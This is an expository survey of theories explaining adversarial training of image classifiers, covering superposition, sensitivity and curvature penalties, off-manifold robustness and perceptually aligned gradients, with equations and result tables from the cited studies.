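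Learning the second feature always reduces the error under ordinary training, but it can increase the error overall under attack, so an adversarially trained network may never learn it. In Zhou and Pei's numerical example, learning the second feature adds several times as much error as it removes, though they chose the values by hand rather than deriving them from training. The argument would also apply to an explicit penalty on sensitivity, since the impure weights would increase that penalty too.

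As a remedy, they label the attacked images with the predictions of an ordinarily trained network, reasoning that it has learned both features. On CIFAR-10, removing these predictions from their method lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and accuracy under PGD by 1.5. This modest effect fits the theory, but softer labels can also help training for other reasons.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, extend the feature-learning theory to adversarial distillation, in which a student network trains on attacked images to match the predictions of a robust teacher. A more robust teacher can produce a worse student. Lee and Chung trace this to training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using six methods, and all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 training images. For a much larger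 design the number was 1,559, so the difficulty depends partly on the network.

In one theoretical model, most images contain a robust feature that the student network can represent (learnable images), and a few contain one that it can't (unlearnable images). The student always learns the first feature. If all the images are learnable, adversarial training brings its robust test error close to zero. If even a handful are unlearnable, the student fits those by memorising their random noise. An attacker can then add that noise to learnable images, raising the robust error on them to at least about one half. A teacher network that is confident about the unlearnable images causes the same failure, whereas one that is uncertain about them prevents it.

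Experiments support the prediction. Across five distillation methods, students averaged 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack when the teacher was uncertain about the hard images and 40.7% when it was confident about them. The two teachers also differed in other ways, but Lee and Chung found that across a wider set of teachers, a teacher's uncertainty on these images predicted student robustness, while its own robustness did not.

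Learning the right feature is therefore not enough for robustness, because a network can still become vulnerable through memorisation. Nakkiran's network similarly lost its robustness by fitting wrong labels. Lee and Chung's theorems concern a student trained without any explicit penalty, so they do not establish whether weight decay or a gradient penalty could replace the uncertain teacher.

### More features than dimensions

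In the dense mixtures example, every feature has its own direction, and a network loses nothing by keeping the features apart. Another group of theories starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than its representation has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in a very small network and noticed a connection to adversarial examples.

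Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use a version with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The input x lists the values of the features, and most of them are usually zero. The network compresses the list and tries to restore it:

h = Wx, followed by x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. A hundred directions can't all be at right angles in 20 dimensions, so if the network stores a hundred features, activating one partly activates others. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because they seldom occur together, so the network stores more of them.

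An attacker can activate many interfering features slightly at the same time. If 100 feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, a change to the input can grow to five times its length before the final ReLU. With only 20 features, all at right angles, it could not grow.

Elhage and colleagues measured superposition as the number of features per dimension and found that vulnerability to attack increased closely with it. Gorton and Lewis found the same pattern using stronger attacks on 30 networks trained on data of varying sparsity, except for a dip in vulnerability where the network stores features in pairs that point in opposite directions. They then tested the reverse effect by training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks at the same sparsity. In the one pair they compared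 in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference. Some of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ImageNet networks adversarially trained at different perturbation radii. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation pattern using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Reconstruction errors were smaller for the more robust networks, and Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. They say they know of no other explanation, but activations that vary in fewer directions might also produce smaller errors, regardless of how much the features overlap.

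If superposition is a main cause of adversarial examples, a network that becomes more robust by reducing interference must represent fewer features or use more dimensions for them. The dense-mixture theory doesn't predict this tradeoff. Gorton and Lewis suggest it as a reason why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

### Which features does the toy model drop?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tests which features adversarial training removes. The experiment uses the same network of 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplies 30 features by 6.0 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The attack radius is 10% of the average input length. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial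 training reduces superposition by dropping non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

The match is striking, but the settings make it easy to obtain. The strong features largely determine the input's length, so the attack radius is about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack can therefore completely overwhelm any weak feature. Elimadi also ran the experiment with equally strong features, and adversarial training again dropped more features than ordinary training. The reduction in superposition therefore doesn't require a separate class of non-robust features.

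Weight decay might well drop the same 70 features. Elimadi reports no such comparison, but a simple calculation that ignores interference suggests it could. Storing a feature reduces the reconstruction error in proportion to the square of the feature's strength, while the weight decay penalty on a column of W depends only on the column's length. The penalty strength needed to drop a feature is therefore (6.0/0.2)² = 900 times as large for a strong feature as for a weak one. Any penalty strength between these two thresholds would drop the weak features and keep the strong ones.

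Elimadi measures superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by 20, and weight decay penalises that same sum. Weight decay would therefore lower this measure almost by definition, whether or not it made the network robust. So a fall in superposition in this toy model can't show that adversarial training does something a parameter-norm penalty does not.

Weight decay may have the opposite effect on a classifier, leading it to keep all its classes and squeeze them into fewer dimensions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose features are the classes themselves. The reconstruction network can drop a feature and accept a small error, but a classifier that drops a class will get every image of that class wrong.

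Stevinson and colleagues first trained small linear networks to identify which group of inputs had the largest total. When the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, they could calculate the best attack from the overlap between the class directions, and PGD found almost the same attack. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Superposition is therefore sufficient for vulnerability in this model, though they stress that it isn't necessary in general.

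In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions before the final layer, the overlap between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with how an attack shifted the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16.

They then removed the narrow layer and raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the transformer's representation fell from 29 to 6, out of 384 available. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79, much as it had when they narrowed the layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that standard regularisation may create adversarial vulnerability. The correlation describes how attacks work, not how often they succeed, so it doesn't establish that the networks with more weight decay were less robust. It does suggest that in a classifier,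 weight decay can increase the interference that adversarial training reduced in the toy models.

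## The case that adversarial training is a local penalty on sensitivity

In some of the toy models, a penalty on sensitivity near the data, in the right norm, would favour much the same features as adversarial training. The strongest version of the penalty view is that adversarial training is itself a penalty on sensitivity. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved this for one form of adversarial training in deep networks.

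### The operator-norm theorem

A network with ReLU activations is piecewise linear. For a given image, some neurons are active and the rest output zero. As long as a change δ doesn't switch any neuron on or off, the class scores f(x) change linearly:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ

Here J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. It stays the same throughout a region of images that activate the same neurons, which I will call a cell. The (p, q) operator norm of J is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a small change inside the cell:

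‖J‖p,q = max over ‖v‖p = 1 of ‖Jv‖q

With p = q = 2, this is the spectral norm of J. It describes the whole network at one image, unlike the spectral norms of the separate weight matrices, which don't depend on the data.

The theorem concerns adversarial training that minimises

loss(x, y) + λ × max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖q

The first term fits the labels of the clean images, and the second grows with the largest change in the class scores that an attack can cause. If the attack can't leave the cell, f(x + δ) − f(x) is Jδ, so the second term equals λε‖J‖p,q. The objective is then ordinary training plus a penalty on the operator norm of J at each training image.

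The full theorem has these conditions:

- the network is piecewise linear, and every point within ε of x lies in the same cell as x
- the attack maximises the Lq distance between the clean and the attacked scores
- p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞
- the attack is PGD in the limit of infinitely large steps

The first condition sets the radius within which the theorem holds, which is the distance from x to the nearest point where a neuron switches. This distance differs from image to image. The last two conditions matter only because the theorem also covers algorithms that approximate the maximum.

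### The attack as power iteration

The standard way to compute a spectral norm is power iteration, which starts from a random direction v and repeats two steps. The first multiplies v by J, which gives the change in scores that v causes. The second multiplies that change by the transpose of J and rescales the result to length 1, which gives the input direction that most increases the change. Suppose J doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Starting from v = (0.6, 0.8), one round gives (0.95, 0.32) and the next gives (0.997, 0.083). The direction approaches (1, 0), and J stretches that direction by a factor of 2, so the spectral norm is 2.

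PGD on the score distance takes the same steps. Running the attacked image x + εv through the network changes the scores by εJv. Backpropagation then multiplies the rescaled change by the transpose of J. Because the step is infinitely large, the previous position has no influence, and projecting back into the allowed radius gives exactly x plus ε times the new direction. The infinite step seems harmless in practice, because when Roth and colleagues increased the step size in adversarial training, robustness rose at first and then stayed level, even at very large step sizes.

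The two methods take the same steps, but neither is guaranteed to find the true maximum. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same doubling matrix with L2 for the input and L∞ for the output. The true norm is again 2, but the first step now keeps only the largest entry of the change in scores. If the random start lies close to the second coordinate axis, which happens with probability 0.295, the iteration stays there and returns 1. For L∞ attacks with an L2 distance between scores, computing the operator norm is NP-hard, so the theorem equates two approximations rather than two exact maxima.

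### Robustness of the penalised networks

Roth and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 under more typical conditions than the theorem requires. They trained networks adversarially with the ordinary label loss, ten PGD steps and an L2 radius of 1.75. They compared these with networks trained under either the data-dependent spectral penalty, which acts on J at the training images, or a global penalty on the layers' spectral norms. They set each penalty's strength so that clean accuracy roughly matched that of adversarial training.

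A seven-layer network reached a clean accuracy of 93.5% with ordinary training, 83.6% with adversarial training, 84.6% with the data-dependent penalty and 81.5% with the global one. Adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty gave about the same robust accuracy across the range of attack strengths. A much larger network gave the same result, with clean accuracies of 91.8% and 91.3%. The global penalty added little robustness, although it reduced clean accuracy the most.

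The networks also differed internally, as the theory predicts. Adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty both greatly reduced the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian, so the representation reacted less to small changes. The global penalty left these values almost unchanged. Both successful methods also enlarged the cells around test images but not around random inputs. Roth and colleagues explain that a good classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep between classes, so a global penalty acts mostly on the steep parts, where there are few images.

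This is good evidence that a penalty can match adversarial training, with two reservations. First, Roth and colleagues measured robustness with PGD and checked that more steps did not change their conclusions, but they did not use a gradient-free attack to rule out gradient masking. Second, the penalty was less local than its name suggests. They found it slightly more stable to penalise the squared length of f(x + εv) − f(x) than the spectral norm, and their settings for the penalty include the same radius of 1.75. The penalised networks therefore seem to have trained on perturbed images too, although power iteration chose the perturbations without using the label.

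### Penalising curvature

The operator norm at x says nothing about how the network behaves once its slope starts to change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, added the next term to the first-order approximation:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the input gradient and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the prediction changes, and that g points in the direction of greatest curvature, ν. The smallest successful L2 perturbation then has length

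(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = c = 1, this length approaches 1 as the curvature ν approaches zero. It is 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12, although the input gradient is the same.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a few extra rounds of training on attacked images greatly reduced the curvature of the loss. At a radius of 4/255, a one-step attack left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 38.0% accuracy, while 20 steps of PGD left it with 0.2%. After the extra training, accuracy was 61.0% under the one-step attack and 56.9% under PGD. This small gap is consistent with a nearly linear loss, for which a single step along the gradient finds almost the worst perturbation.

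To find out whether low curvature causes the robustness or only accompanies it, they trained networks with a penalty on curvature, called CURE, in place of the attack:

γ‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖²

The vector z has length 1 and follows the signs of the input gradient, h is a short fixed distance, and γ sets the strength. The distance matters because the scores of a ReLU network have no curvature inside a cell and bend only where neurons switch. The operator-norm theorem excludes such switches.

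The curvature penalty raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from zero to 36.3% for a ResNet-18 and 41.4% for a larger Wide ResNet, compared with 43.7% and 45.8% for adversarial training. A gradient-free attack on the larger network did no better than PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely. Lower curvature therefore seems to cause much of the robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from higher-order effects or poorly tuned settings.

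### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere within the radius:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇loss(x)|

An attack δ of size at most ε can raise the loss by at most |δ·∇loss(x)| + γ(ε, x), where γ(ε, x) is the largest error of the linear approximation to the loss within ε of x. A network is therefore robust at x if its clean loss and both terms are small. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) adds both terms to the clean loss, computing the first with the δ for which the linear approximation is worst.

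This penalty came from a study of failures in adversarial training. Training with only one or two PGD steps gave a γ of around 10 and 0% robust accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. One-step adversarial training is the version closest to the first-order formula, but it fails here because the network learns a loss surface so curved that the formula no longer holds.

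Penalising γ alone also keeps the slope small. For the usual classification loss, Qin and colleagues showed that |δ·∇loss(x)| is at most about √(2γ/p), where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, the limit is 0.15. The loss curves whenever the predicted probabilities change, so it can be nearly linear only where they barely change. The same reasoning may explain why CURE works even though it penalises changes in the gradient rather than its size.

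Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on networks from both papers and on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Robust, as first reported | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| CURE, Wide ResNet | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

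Both penalties do make networks robust, but LLR's lead over adversarial training is smaller than it appears in the table. When Qin and colleagues adversarially trained a network with the same architecture and activation function as their LLR network, it reached 49.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, against 52.8% for LLR.

On ImageNet, with perturbations of 4/255, local linearity regularization (LLR) reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and trained in about a fifth of the time. At 16/255, accuracy under attack fell to about 6% for both methods, and LLR's clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

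These results may be hard to reproduce. *SOAR* (2020) describes failed attempts to reproduce CURE, with both the public code and a new implementation, and cites a similar failure for LLR. However, Qin and colleagues got up to 45.5% with their own version of CURE, more than the original paper reported.

Like adversarial training, LLR searches within the radius at every training step, but it looks for the point where the loss is least linear, and the search can take as few as two steps. CURE avoids this search but, unlike LLR, falls short of adversarial training.

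### Where the equivalence stops

The theorem uses a distance between scores, while adversarial training normally uses the label loss. Suppose a perturbation raises all ten CIFAR-10 class scores by 5. The predicted probabilities and the label loss stay the same, but the scores move an L2 distance of 5 × √10, or about 16, and the operator norm includes this whole distance. The label loss also flattens out for confident, correct predictions, as in the linear case, but the operator norm does not account for confidence.

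This difference can matter in practice. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) tested networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations and found that the damage from real attacks tracked the growth of the error more closely than it tracked the operator norm, especially at small radii. The two measures seem closer in image classification. Roth and colleagues found that attacks on the label loss aligned strongly with the directions that J stretches most, and their label-free penalty matched adversarial training on that loss.

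The restriction to a single cell is harder to defend. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the proof would be difficult to extend to attacks that switch neurons. They argue that J only has to stay roughly constant, and they measured that it does up to the training radius in both the adversarially trained and the penalised networks. But J does not stay roughly constant in ordinary networks, and the penalised networks started from an ordinary one, so the theorem describes the end of training better than the beginning.

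Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, tried a penalty that uses no information from outside the cell. At each ReLU layer, they take the difference between the values before and after the activation and pass it through the remaining layers with their activations left out. They penalise the network if adding a multiple of the result to the scores would change its prediction. They trained on handwritten digits and tested with AutoAttack, measuring the L2 radius as a fraction of the image's L2 norm.

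| Radius | Ordinary training | Single-cell penalty | Adversarial training, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 88.5% | 93.7% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 76.0% |

The match at radius 0.02 is weak evidence, because the ordinary network is nearly as accurate there. At larger radii the penalty helps a lot but falls well short of adversarial training. Johnson and Rim point out that PGD can follow the loss across cell boundaries and that the directions their penalty uses ignore the label. Their penalty also only approximates the most sensitive directions, so crossing boundaries may not explain the whole gap. Still, the penalties that matched adversarial training, LLR and apparently the one Roth and colleagues used, measure the network at points away from the training image.

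### A penalty can select features

If two objectives are equal for every possible network, the same networks, with the same features, minimise both. Wherever adversarial training and an explicit sensitivity penalty are equivalent in this way, "penalises sensitivity" and "selects features" are compatible descriptions of adversarial training.

The clearest case is a two-class problem in which the classifier may be any function, where adversarial training is exactly equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty. If training minimises the share of wrong predictions, the penalty is the share of correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, showed that this term behaves like a penalty on the boundary's perimeter. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising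 in adversarial machine learning* (2022) makes explicit that the penalty depends on how the two classes are distributed, so it is larger when the boundary passes through regions with more data.

The example from Tsipras and colleagues has one reliable coordinate and 10,000 weak ones. At radius 0.08, this penalty adds almost 100 percentage points to the error of a boundary based on the average of the weak coordinates, but nothing to the 5% error of one based on the reliable coordinate. Minimising the error plus the penalty therefore makes the classifier switch from the average to the robust feature, the reliable coordinate, even though neither the error nor the penalty is defined in terms of features.

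The operator norm of J also depends on the data, because J depends on which neurons each training image activates. To lower the norm without losing accuracy, a network has to rely on patterns that differ strongly between classes, since these need less amplification. Which features a penalty favours also depends on the choice of norm. In Li and Li's model, a gradient penalty favoured the robust feature in L1 and the non-robust one in L2. A penalty that only approximates adversarial training may therefore reach similar robust accuracy through different features.

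There is a little direct evidence that an explicit penalty changes a deep network's features. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network on photographs of house numbers using CURE, which penalizes curvature instead of training on attacked images. When they attacked this network, the perturbed images came to resemble digits of the wrong class, as Tsipras and colleagues had seen with adversarially trained networks. The evidence is limited to a few example images from one dataset.

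## The case that the features follow from robustness, however it is obtained

The third view is that any method of making a network robust will also change its features. It therefore predicts the digits that appeared in attacks on the curvature-penalised network. Most of the evidence concerns input gradients, which researchers can compute no matter how a network was trained.

### Readable gradients from several kinds of training

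Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss, changing only its scale, and found that adversarially trained networks have readable gradients. They then let an attack change Restricted ImageNet images by an L2 distance of 40, 40 times the training radius, and the results looked like images of another class. They explain that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network that also ignores them has to rely on things people can see. This explanation does not depend on anything specific to adversarial training.

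Penalties may have produced the same effect even earlier. Tsipras and colleagues credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with finding that networks trained on digits and characters with an input-gradient penalty had gradients that matched human perception better. However, Ganz, Kawar and Elad write in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2023) that no earlier work on such penalties showed perceptually aligned gradients.

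Santurkar and colleagues generated whole images with an adversarially trained classifier. They drew a random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to one class, then followed the gradient that raised the score of that class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated this with randomized smoothing, which replaces a network's output with its average over many noisy copies of the image:

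smoothed f(x) = average over noise u of f(x + u)

Smoothing guarantees that no L2 change below a computable size can alter the prediction. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network trained on images with random noise, and its gradients could also be used to turn images into recognisable members of a chosen class. More noise makes the smoothed network more robust, and it also tended to produce a single object instead of parts scattered across the image. The evidence consists of example pictures, and many of the generated images lacked overall coherence.

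This result shows that gradients can be readable without adversarial training, but it is weaker evidence about features. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so smoothing averages out whatever varies from one noisy copy to the next. Smoothing could therefore make gradients readable even if the underlying network had learned the same features as before.

Readable gradients do not require much robustness either. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially at several L∞ radii. Even at a radius of 1/255, the gradients followed the image, and clean accuracy was 91.0%, against 90.9% for ordinary training. Under PGD, this network's accuracy was 34% at 4/255 but only 4.5% at 8/255, compared with 47% at 8/255 for a network trained at that radius. A readable gradient is therefore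 a poor guide to a network's robustness, although even the least robust of these networks was far more robust than an ordinary one.

### Off-manifold robustness

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed a mechanism that would apply to all these methods. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Srinivas et al. model this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Any small change to an image then combines a change along the surface, towards other natural images, and a change perpendicular to it. A network is off-manifold robust if it reacts much less to changes that leave the surface than to changes along it.

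Let u be random noise, u_off the part of it that leaves the manifold, and f one of the network's outputs. Srinivas and colleagues measure relative off-manifold robustness by the ratio

average of [f(x + u_off) − f(x)]² / average of [f(x + u) − f(x)]²

A small ratio means that little of the network's reaction to noise comes from the off-manifold part.

For very small noise, f changes by the dot product of its gradient with the noise. The average square of that change is the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient. If the noise can only point off the manifold, only the off-manifold part of the gradient counts. The ratio therefore equals

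‖off-manifold part of ∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

and a network is off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies nearly along the manifold. In two dimensions, with a horizontal line as the manifold, a gradient of (3, 4) gives a ratio of 16/25, or 64%. If the second entry shrinks to 0.3, the ratio falls to 1%, and the gradient points almost straight along the line. For larger noise the equivalence also depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

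This could explain why ordinary gradients look like noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and Srinivas and colleagues estimate its manifold with 128 dimensions. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off the manifold, because most of the dimensions lie off it.

### The gradient of the best possible classifier

A gradient along the manifold need not show the object, since it could equally follow the background. To deal with this, Srinivas and colleagues consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of every class for every image. Its gradient for class y is

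∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇ log p(x|j)

The term ∇ log p(x|y) is the direction that makes x a more typical image of class y. The sum averages these directions over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. All of these directions lie along the manifold, so the difference between the first term and the average does too.

Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs and the backgrounds are unrelated to the label. Changing the background makes the image more or less typical of both classes by the same amount, so its contribution cancels in the formula and only the parts of the image that distinguish cats from dogs remain. Srinivas and colleagues call these parts the signal, and they hypothesize that people find a gradient readable exactly when it lies along the manifold of the signal. In some tasks, the signal can't be separated from the background this way. With many varied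 classes, for instance, the background may help predict the label.

In the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, a gradient that lies along the data manifold can still point to fragile features. The one reliable coordinate is always +1 or −1, while the weak coordinates vary continuously, so a small change that stays within the data can alter only the weak ones. The gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier runs along these weak coordinates, which are also the ones an attack exploits. Off-manifold robustness doesn't rule this out, because it compares a model's sensitivity off the manifold with its sensitivity along it and limits neither. To explain why robust networks have readable gradients, one must also assume that in natural images the predictive directions along the manifold are mostly ones that people can see.

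### Why a uniform penalty acts unevenly

Neither an input-gradient penalty nor an attack within an L2 radius is told where the manifold lies. Srinivas and colleagues argue that both nevertheless act mainly off it. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so the penalty splits into two terms:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖on-manifold part‖² + λ‖off-manifold part‖²

To classify the training images, the network's output has to change along the manifold, from one class to another, so reducing the on-manifold part makes the data harder to fit. Reducing the off-manifold part does not affect the fit, because no training image lies in those directions.

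This holds exactly in a linear model. Suppose there are two training points, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and a model w·x is trained to minimise squared error. Then w = (1, b) fits perfectly for any b, because the second coordinate is 0 at both points. Adding 0.1 × ‖w‖² to the average error gives w = (0.91, 0). The penalty removes the off-manifold weight b completely and shrinks the useful weight by only 9%. The same argument applies to adversarial training wherever the first-order formula holds.

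The argument also predicts that accuracy will eventually drop as the penalty's weight increases. Once the off-manifold part is small, the penalty can fall further only if the network reacts less to real differences between images.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an input-gradient penalty, a penalty on how much random noise changes the output, randomized smoothing, and L2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, to estimate the manifold's directions around each image. They then measured how much random perturbations of equal size on and off the manifold changed the output.

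With little or no regularisation, the networks reacted more strongly to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. As training strength grew, the off-manifold reaction shrank steadily while the on-manifold reaction stayed roughly constant. At high strengths, the on-manifold reaction and accuracy fell too. The pattern was the same across methods, which supports the idea of a shared mechanism.

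A network can come to react less to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones without its gradient lying along the manifold. With 128 dimensions on the manifold and 2,944 off it, equal reactions would put about 96% of the gradient's squared length off the manifold. An even split would require the off-manifold reaction to be nearly five times smaller than the on-manifold one.

To measure readability, Srinivas and colleagues compared each gradient with a diffusion model's score, the direction that would make an image more probable. They used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on AlexNet's activations. For all the methods, similarity rose with the strength of training, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. They call the networks near the peak Bayes-aligned and those beyond it excessively robust. With adversarial training on a small version of ImageNet, similarity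 also rose and then fell.

Another test placed a letter "A" that carried no information about the label beside each handwritten digit. An ordinary network already reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. In an adversarially trained network, the difference was much larger, as the theory predicts if robust training makes gradients follow the signal.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion score is only a stand-in for the Bayes-optimal gradient. The score includes the background, which cancels in the Bayes-optimal gradient. The main CIFAR-10 comparison also used no class information, because the diffusion model did not use labels and the classifier's gradients were summed over all ten classes. Repeating the comparison with a single class and a diffusion model that used labels gave similar results.

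Robustness alone also cannot guarantee that the gradients of the class scores are readable. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function of the image to every class score, which changes the gradient of every score but not the predicted probabilities. *Correcting Flows* argues that adversarial training protects against such manipulation because the attack depends on the gradients. But the attack follows the gradient of the loss, which this change does not affect, so robust networks can be altered in the same way. Srinivas and colleagues measured gradients of the scores, so the readability of those gradients must come partly from how training happens to set the scores. The loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues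 plotted do not have this problem.

The theorem proves that off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients occur together when the noise is small. As Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge, they did not prove that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness in deep networks. The argument about penalties and the experiments support that step. Some later work still treats the mechanism as established. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses it to justify building a measure of visual similarity on adversarially trained networks.

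### How similar are the gradients?

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared gradients more directly on full-sized ImageNet images. They used three Swin transformers of the same design, one trained ordinarily, one trained adversarially, and one trained with an L1 input-gradient penalty that gave it nearly the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network. For each of 10,000 images, they correlated the size of the class-score gradient at each pixel with the edge strength there, both on a logarithmic scale.

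The average correlation was +0.56 for both robust networks and −0.45 for the ordinary one, whose gradients were largest in flat regions. The figures were almost the same for loss gradients, so the result does not depend on which gradient is used, a choice that complicates the CIFAR-10 tests. By this measure, a penalty on clean images fully reproduces the readable gradients of adversarial training.

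The two robust networks differ on other measurements. The adversarially trained network has sparser gradients, with more values very close to zero, and nearly all of the difference comes from the green colour channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that this was linked to the special role of green in how cameras record images, but could not test this. Doubling the penalty on the green channel slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

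The networks also differ on clean images that they misclassify, where the adversarially trained network nearly always has large loss gradients and the penalised one often has small ones. A small gradient there means that small changes to the image would hardly help correct the error. The two networks have similar gradient norms and curvature at the clean image, but both quantities grow faster in the penalised network as an attack moves away from it. The edge correlation describes the networks only at clean images, where the penalty acts, so it may overstate how alike they are.

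### From readable gradients to robustness

If off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients are equivalent for small changes, then training a network to have readable gradients should make it more robust. Ganz and colleagues tested this on clean images by adding a loss term that rewards alignment between the gradient of each class score and a target direction. Unlike penalties on gradient size, this term does not depend on the gradient's length.

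They tried several kinds of target. The simplest points from the current image towards an image that represents the class, which can be an arbitrary example, the class average, or the nearest neighbour from that class. The most elaborate is the difference between a diffusion model's score for the class and its score for images in general, which estimates the Bayes-optimal gradient by the formula above. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

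| Training | Clean | L2, radius 0.5 | L∞, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned with one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned with nearest neighbours | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned with diffusion gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

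Aligning gradients made networks more robust, and stronger alignment increased robustness further. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, alignment with diffusion gradients beat L2 adversarial training, with 66% accuracy under L2 attack compared with 46%. It did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy was 25% under L2 attack and 5.5% under L∞ attack.

It is less clear that the robustness comes from the targets being meaningful to people. One arbitrary image per class worked about as well as the class average. With either target, the difference between the target directions for two classes is the same for every image. A network that matched such targets in both length and direction would be a linear classifier, so these targets push the network towards smoothness whatever the representative images show. Nearest-neighbour targets change from image to image, and they gave the least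 robustness. Ganz and colleagues did not include a smooth but meaningless target, which would be a useful control. The diffusion gradients did best, which suggests that content matters as well.

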